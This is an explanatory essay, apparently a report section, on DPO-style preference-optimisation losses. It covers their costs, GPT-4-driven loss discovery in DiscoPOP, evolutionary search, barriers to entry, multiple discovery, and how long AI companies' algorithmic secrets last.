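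Experiments on language models cost more, but often not much more. The next table prices three projects at $3 per GPU-hour, the figure Li used for H100 chips in 2026. Actual prices vary by chip and year, so the other amounts are rough estimates.

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One training run for DiscoPOP, 7B model | 4 | $12 |
| About 100 such runs | 400 | $1,200 |
| DPO on Tülu 3's 8B model | 80 | $240 |
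| Li's study, about 240 runs | 235 | $705 |

Li's runs averaged less than one GPU-hour because the training sets and most of the models were small. The study also needed no judge model, since a program can check the answers to school mathematics problems. Li, the only author, concludes that groups with modest computing resources can run such comparisons.

The budget limited the study. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA and describes full training at that size as infeasible on the available hardware. Each offline run had one H100 with 80 GB of memory. Training all the parameters of a 7B model with a standard optimiser takes about 112 GB, so it would have needed at least two chips. Reinforcement learning needed two chips per run even for smaller models, and Li left it out at 3B and 7B.

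KTO required far more resources. Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared four existing methods on seven models, which took 28 training runs before they had tested KTO. The largest model had 30 billion parameters. Training a model of that size with a standard optimiser takes about 480 GB of memory, or six 80 GB chips, before counting the reference model. They used an optimiser that stores less, but still needed a cluster. They also paid for human judgments. DPOP's largest model had 72 billion parameters, but the team wanted to produce a strong model as well as test a loss.

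University teams often relied on sponsors. For DiscoPOP, Microsoft provided cloud credits and the Prague company GoodAI sponsored the hardware. Hong and colleagues worked with models of up to seven billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

Published figures understate the full cost of inventing a method because they usually cover the final experiments but not failed ideas, repeated runs or researchers' salaries. Tuning can also multiply the cost. SimPO's settings allow 12 combinations of β and γ at each learning rate, so grading all of them once on AlpacaEval 2 would cost $120 per learning rate for each starting model.

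### A language model that proposes losses

If a new loss takes one line of code and a test takes half an hour, a program can do much of the work of developing losses. Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* by asking GPT-4 to invent preference losses. They called the one they selected DiscoPOP, short for Discovered Preference Optimization.

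The search worked as a loop:

1. The researchers gave GPT-4 the code for several known losses, including DPO, a hinge loss, IPO and a pairwise version of KTO, with the MT-Bench score that each had achieved.
2. GPT-4 replied with a short explanation of its next idea, a name for the loss and a Python function.
3. A program checked that the function ran and returned output of the right shape. If it failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.
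4. The program used the new loss to train a 7B Gemma model on a public set of about 7,000 preference pairs. This took about 30 minutes on eight A100 chips.
5. GPT-4, now acting as the judge, graded the trained model on MT-Bench. The score went back into the conversation, and GPT-4 proposed another loss.

Lu and colleagues tested about 100 losses this way. At $10 per evaluation, the grading would have cost about $1,000, nearly as much as the estimated computing time.

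The researchers first tried the method on a simpler problem, training a network to classify small images. GPT-4 began with label smoothing, a known technique, then adjusted it, switched to a squared error and finally combined the two. Each step improved the result. The search for preference losses followed a similar pattern, and most of the best results were blends of existing functions.

DiscoPOP is one of these blends. If x is β times the gap between the log-ratios,

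loss = (1 − w) · log(1 + e^(−x)) + w · e^(−x), where w = σ(x / 0.05)

The first part is the DPO loss and the second is the exponential loss, which Tang and colleagues had included in their GPO family four months earlier. The weight w is close to 0 when the rejected response has gained on the chosen one, which makes the formula almost pure DPO. When the chosen response has gained, w is close to 1 and the exponential loss dominates. The paper prints the formula twice, the first time with the sign of the DPO part reversed.

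The search fixed β at 0.05, which gives these values:

| Gap between log-ratios | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.5 | 0.656 | 0.878 |
| 3 | 0.621 | 0.849 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 0.607 |
| 50 | 0.079 | 0.082 |

DPO's loss falls steadily as the gap grows, but DiscoPOP's has a dip just below a gap of 0 and a hump just above it. Training starts at a gap of 0, where DiscoPOP's loss rises as the gap grows, so the first updates push the chosen response down relative to the rejected one. The worked pair, with a gap of 3, has a slightly higher loss than it had before training. A pair's loss doesn't drop below the bottom of the dip until its gap reaches about 4.8.

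A person deriving a loss from theory would probably have rejected this shape. Lu and colleagues call it surprising and suggest it might help by adding randomness or by changing the order in which the model learns from examples. But in the film-review task, with β = 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews when it should have written positive ones, and they suspect it was caught in the dip. Training also failed when β was 2.5 or higher. GPT-4 had optimised the formula for a single value of β, and the formula was unreliable far from that value.

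### How good were the discovered losses?

The next table compares DPO with four of the seven discovered losses named in the paper. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates, with standard errors of at most about 0.7 points. The summary scores are raw win rates against summaries that people had preferred.

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained by Lu and colleagues | 7.888 | 12.8 | 88.3 |
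| DPO, model released by Hugging Face | 7.810 | 14.7 | – |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 11.4 | 84.7 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.9 | 88.5 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 15.6 | 85.0 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 14.8 | 87.6 |

The MT-Bench scores are weak evidence because the search used them to select the losses. Even if all 100 losses had been equally good, the best measured score would have been about 2.5 standard deviations above the average by chance. DBAQL scored highest on MT-Bench, but it led DPO by only 0.09 points, and the two DPO models differed from each other by 0.08. On AlpacaEval 2, which the search had not used, DBAQL did worse than both DPO models.

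DiscoPOP performed better. On AlpacaEval 2, it beat the team's own DPO model by 2 points but scored practically the same as Hugging Face's DPO model. In the film-review task, it obtained more reward than DPO at low values of β. On summaries, it was slightly behind DPO, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

PADLL did about as well as DiscoPOP with a much simpler change. It multiplies the DPO loss by 0.9, or by half that on pairs where the gap is negative. Lu and colleagues highlighted DiscoPOP partly because of its unusual shape.

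The experiment therefore showed that GPT-4 could propose usable losses at low cost and with little human help. Every run used the same β and learning rate, so the experiment did not establish that any of these losses was better than carefully tuned DPO.

### Searching by evolution

In November 2024, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues presented a different kind of search in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*. They defined a family of losses with adjustable parameters and used an algorithm to tune those parameters. Jakob Foerster of Oxford worked on both this project and DiscoPOP.

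The Mirror Preference Optimization family replaces DPO's KL penalty with a Bregman divergence, a more general measure of distance. Repeating the DPO derivation then gives a loss in which an increasing function replaces the logarithm in the log-ratio. The loss is DPO's when that function is the logarithm. A one-stage version without a reference model becomes ORPO when the function is the log-odds.

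Alfano and colleagues represented the unknown functions with small neural networks of 126 hidden units, and restricted the weights so that each function could only increase. They then used an evolution strategy, which works by trial and error:

1. Draw 128 random changes to the networks' parameters and apply each in both directions, which produces 256 slightly different losses.
2. Train a separate agent with each loss.
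3. Measure how much reward each agent obtains over 100 attempts at the task.
4. Move the parameters towards the changes that gave better results, and repeat.

This would be expensive with language models. At four GPU-hours per run, as in the DiscoPOP search, one round of 256 losses would take 1,024 GPU-hours and cost about $3,000. Alfano and colleagues instead trained simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the true reward is known and no judge is needed. They made preference data by comparing pairs of recorded movements, and in some experiments they reversed a share of the labels or mixed data from good and bad performers.

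Most existing methods struggled with noisy and mixed-quality data, and in each setting the search found a loss that clearly outperformed them. The main feature the discovered losses shared was that they kept training the policy long after the chosen movement had become more probable than the rejected one. SimPO's margin has a similar purpose.

Alfano and colleagues then used what they had learned from the algorithm's search to design a loss for language models by hand. It starts as supervised fine-tuning and gradually shifts to preference training, whereas ORPO gives the two parts fixed weights. They report that it outperformed the baselines on a language model task.

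## What does the speed of this work show about the barrier to entry?

The rush of DPO variants seems to show that small groups can now contribute to the methods for training language models. The argument has three premises:

1. Many groups produced new variants within a short time.
2. They needed little money and little specialised knowledge.
3. Their variants were real contributions.

The speed of this work shows that, by 2024, the barrier to extending a published method with models and data that other people had paid for had become low. The barrier was not low for proving that an extension was better, coming up with an idea like DPO, or using a new method in a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time.

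### How well do the premises hold up?

At least 21 new losses appeared in eighteen months, from start-ups, universities and large companies, but this count leaves out everyone who tried and failed. The sociologist Robert Merton observed in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that historians usually know which scientists solved a problem, but not how many others were working on it. If 30 groups tried to improve on DPO and 21 produced a publishable loss, the barrier was low, but if 2,000 tried, it was higher, and the number of variants mostly reflects how many groups tried. Interest in language models grew quickly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so more papers were likely even if the work had become no easier.

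The claim about money holds for the final experiments, since one training run could cost as little as $12. The claim about knowledge is weaker, because most of the inventors worked at research universities or company laboratories. They could derive a loss from an objective and knew which baselines and benchmarks other researchers would expect.

GPT-4 wrote the losses for DiscoPOP, but the work still depended on this expertise. Lu and colleagues had already done the hard part by narrowing the problem to choosing one function of the gap between log-ratios.

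Most of the variants have not produced a better model than DPO when both are tuned equally carefully. By a looser standard, several still count as real contributions, such as KTO for its use of unpaired ratings and IPO for its analysis of one-sided preferences. But these are a minority, so the number of variants overstates the number of real contributions.

### Four barriers instead of one

The phrase "barrier to entry" covers at least four tasks of very different difficulty.

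| Task | What it took | Who managed it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a new loss based on DPO | A changed line of code and a few training runs | The inventors of at least 21 methods |
| Show that the loss is better | Equal tuning and many repeated runs | Few groups tried, and most found little difference |
| Have the idea behind DPO | A new use of public formulas | One team, with two others close |
| Use the loss in a frontier model | Large amounts of computing power, data and engineering | A small number of companies |

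Showing an improvement was harder than proposing one, but cost only partly explains why so few groups tried. If scores vary between runs as much as Li found, comparing 20 losses with 40 runs each would take 800 runs. That would cost roughly $2,400 with small models, at about one GPU-hour per run, or about $190,000 with the 80 GPU-hours that Ai2 needed for DPO on Tülu 3's 8B model, before any tuning. Many of the inventors could have afforded the small-model comparison, but its results would have applied only to small models and might well have shown that their own loss made no difference.

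DPO itself also took few resources to develop. Rafailov and colleagues used models of up to six billion parameters and built on published mathematics. Ziegler and colleagues were already training language models with a KL-penalised reward in 2019, yet no one published the DPO loss until May 2023. IPO followed less than five months later. During those four years, researchers lacked the insight that the intractable constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. There may also have been too few people looking for such an insight, since far fewer researchers worked on preference training before ChatGPT.

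The loss is only a small part of the work of training a frontier model. A university group that tests a loss with one pass over UltraFeedback is unlikely to find and fix problems like the one formatting tokens caused in Llama 3.

### Does the pattern extend beyond DPO?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation the original papers had used. About half of the innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips, the number that Meng and colleagues used to measure SimPO's speed. About half needed no more total computation than training GPT-2. The experiments behind the Transformer ran on a single machine with eight P100s, which are much older chips.

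This is better evidence of a low barrier than the DPO variants provide, because the developers of leading open models chose to use every innovation on the list. But the estimates leave out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each paper, and most later tests at larger scale. They also exclude post-training, the stage that includes DPO. Barnett suggests that post-training methods may take less computation to develop, but warns that this could change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

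The barrier also seems to be rising. Among innovations that required significant computation, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the amount a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold, so the cost of the experiments nearly doubled each year. If the trend continued, the median innovation would involve about 1,000 H100 chips by 2028.

Research on post-training has also moved from DPO towards more expensive reinforcement learning, so the number of variants from 2024 is a poor guide to how low the barrier is in 2026.

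### Independent discovery or follow-on work?

A common objection is that the variants were not separate discoveries, because DPO was already public. The literature on multiple discovery helps make this objection precise.

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases. Robert Merton called them "multiples" and described the hypothesis behind the list, that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers work on the problem. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he had gone further in 1961, arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that those made only once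 need a special explanation.

Two discoveries can count as independent even if the discoverers share a background, which the theory of multiple discovery predicts. They don't count as independent if either discoverer had access to the other's result. By that test, the variants are follow-on work to DPO, because their inventors knew the DPO paper and most of them changed one part of its loss.

A few variants look independent of each other, such as the squared-error losses that fit the gap to a reward model's scores. These suggest that DPO made certain next steps obvious to people who knew it well, but they don't show how easy DPO was to find.

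RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO, which all appeared in April and May 2023, are the best candidate for a simultaneous discovery at the level of DPO itself. The short gaps between them make it likely that the teams worked largely independently, and the general idea was probably already circulating. But only Rafailov and colleagues derived their loss from the RLHF objective, and most later variants reuse that derivation.

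Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for multiples. They counted papers as a multiple if each had independently displaced the same earlier reference, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the older one. Most DPO variants would not qualify, because papers that cite a variant usually cite DPO too.

The results support Merton's main argument but not his statistical model, because a few discoveries have many independent discoverers while most have few. If training methods follow the same pattern, many groups may think of averaging a loss over tokens, but very few may think of something like DPO's derivation.

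Merton also asked when duplicated effort is wasteful. It may be wasteful on routine problems, which he called the "small change" of science and which are sure to be solved once someone works on them seriously. On hard problems, having more groups raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each group has an independent 5% chance of finding an idea within a year, the chance that at least one finds it is 23% with five groups and 92% with 50. Replacing the function in DPO's loss looks routine by this description, but finding DPO does not.

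### Free models and the reward for novelty

Entry was easy partly because a few organisations with larger budgets shared their models and data for free. Pretraining the smallest Llama 2 model, which Meta paid for, took as much GPU time as about 46,000 runs like those in the DiscoPOP search. If these organisations stopped sharing, a university group with a good idea for a loss could still test it on old models, but not on current ones.

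Academic rewards may also have inflated the number of variants. Merton argued that science rewards originality so heavily that researchers hide early results, fight over who was first and publish prematurely to claim credit. Some of this behavior appears in work on DPO variants, where some papers claimed to be first but overlooked earlier work. A new loss is easy to name and to compare with DPO in a table, and it probably brings more credit than a finding that ten losses perform alike.

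Length-normalised DPO, the change that developers adopted most, fits this account because it began as a side experiment and not as a named method. But Merton was writing about science in general, and the effect of these incentives on DPO research is a guess.

### How long do algorithmic secrets last?

If small groups can find new loss functions so easily, a company may struggle to keep a new one secret. Secrecy matters beyond preference training because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability, by a factor of about three each year according to an estimate that Barnett cites.

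Advocates of stronger protection stress that a small idea can be worth a lot. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies from Chinese spies*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that companies increasingly leave such insights unpublished for commercial reasons, and that securing them is more neglected than securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

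*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that secrecy is unlikely to last, because information about improvements leaks quickly and researchers have reproduced breakthroughs from very little of it. The paper opposes controls on ideas as a main strategy, partly because they could hold back useful progress and invite abuse, but it allows that a few very dangerous areas might need them.

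*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that employees who change jobs take their general know-how with them, even if contracts forbid them to reveal specific secrets. In a survey the paper cites, a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. That figure covers a broad workforce and may not describe researchers at the leading companies.

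Everyone accepts that short ideas spread easily, and the disagreement is partly about whether this calls for more security. That would be worthwhile if the ideas stay valuable for years, but not if rivals will find them within weeks anyway.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list DPO as an example of a post-training insight. They write that a secret can lose its value when a better method replaces it or someone else discovers it, and that its advantage may last for weeks or years, depending on the idea. They give no measurements to support this range, and only one of the 20 experts they consulted specialised in AI research.

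DPO's history suggests how long different kinds of ideas might stay private. A company that had found DPO itself in 2019 might have kept the advantage for as long as four years. After DPO was published in May 2023, other groups could build on the same framework, so a company with a private variant could expect one of them to publish something similar within months.

This affects how much protection makes sense. At RAND's strictest level, researchers would work in isolated, shielded facilities, could not work on the secrets remotely and might live on site. The experts disagreed about whether these measures were worth the burden. They would be hard to justify for a one-line change to a published loss function, but easier to justify for an idea with no public predecessor.

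AI may further shorten the time a method stays secret, since programs can already search for new loss functions within a known framework. It may also make researchers publish less. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. Tao, who was writing about open research problems, fears that people will stop sharing promising directions. If that happened in machine learning, fewer groups would have a public starting point like the DPO paper.

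### Two secrets that came out

Direct evidence about company secrets is scarce, but Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives two useful cases in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026).

The Chinchilla scaling laws describe how to divide computing power between the size of a model and the amount of training data. Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before Google DeepMind published them. The three companies may have discovered them independently, with OpenAI and Anthropic keeping quiet, or information may have passed between them.

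The other is OpenAI's o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI kept it secret for at least ten months, until September 2024, and Shlegeris has heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors knew the technique. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with a published method, only four months after o1 came out. A public alternative thus appeared a little over a year after the secrecy began, and much of the protection seems to have ended once competitors could see from the product what was possible.

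Shlegeris concludes that AI companies have little algorithmic "secret sauce", partly because models with public weights are not far behind the best closed ones. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay disputes that evidence, arguing that open models concentrate on coding and agent tasks, may have trained on benchmark questions, and lag further behind on other tasks. Shlegeris acknowledges that open models probably learned from the outputs of closed ones, so their developers' methods can be further behind than the models' performance suggests. He expects the insiders' advantage to grow if one company pulls far ahead and feels less pressure to release its models.

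### What is harder to copy than a formula?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe helps only someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without these resources could sell it.

Li's low score for SimPO suggests that a public formula can be of little use without suitable settings. Someone with only the formula could easily have concluded that the method was worthless.

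However, newcomers can soon find good settings. At 80 GPU-hours per run, trying 18 combinations, as T-Tech did for DPO, would cost about $4,300.

Data can offer longer protection than a loss function. Knowing the formula for DPO doesn't allow anyone to reconstruct the human comparisons that Meta collected. But some methods for creating data are as simple to state as a loss function. Ai2's rule for Olmo 3 pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's, and anyone can apply it with public models.

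Unpublished negative results may be the hardest asset for an outsider to notice. RAND's scheme for analysing its expert workshop includes the importance of knowing what does not work. A company that tested 20 loss functions in 2023 and found little difference between them could have spent the following year on better data, while its competitors read papers that each reported an improvement on DPO. But someone could pass on the conclusion of those tests in a conversation, even if they couldn't pass on the evidence that way.

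### Ideas that never left a laboratory

Published work on DPO and its variants cannot show how many ideas companies kept to themselves. A company may have found DPO before the Stanford team did, or may now use a loss that clearly beats it, without leaving any public evidence.

Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other scientists later rediscovered them. Historians know this because his notes survived and became public. Company records are private, so outsiders cannot check for similar cases in AI.

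The known cases also give a biased picture of how long secrets last. A secret enters the record only when it leaks, its owner reveals it, or someone else makes the same discovery. The longest-lasting secrets are therefore the most likely to be missing, so an average over known cases will probably be too short.

Companies could supply some of the missing evidence without revealing current secrets by stating when they first found methods that others have since published. Enough of these dates would give a rough estimate of how long others take to rediscover an idea, though the estimate would leave out ideas that no one outside the companies has found.
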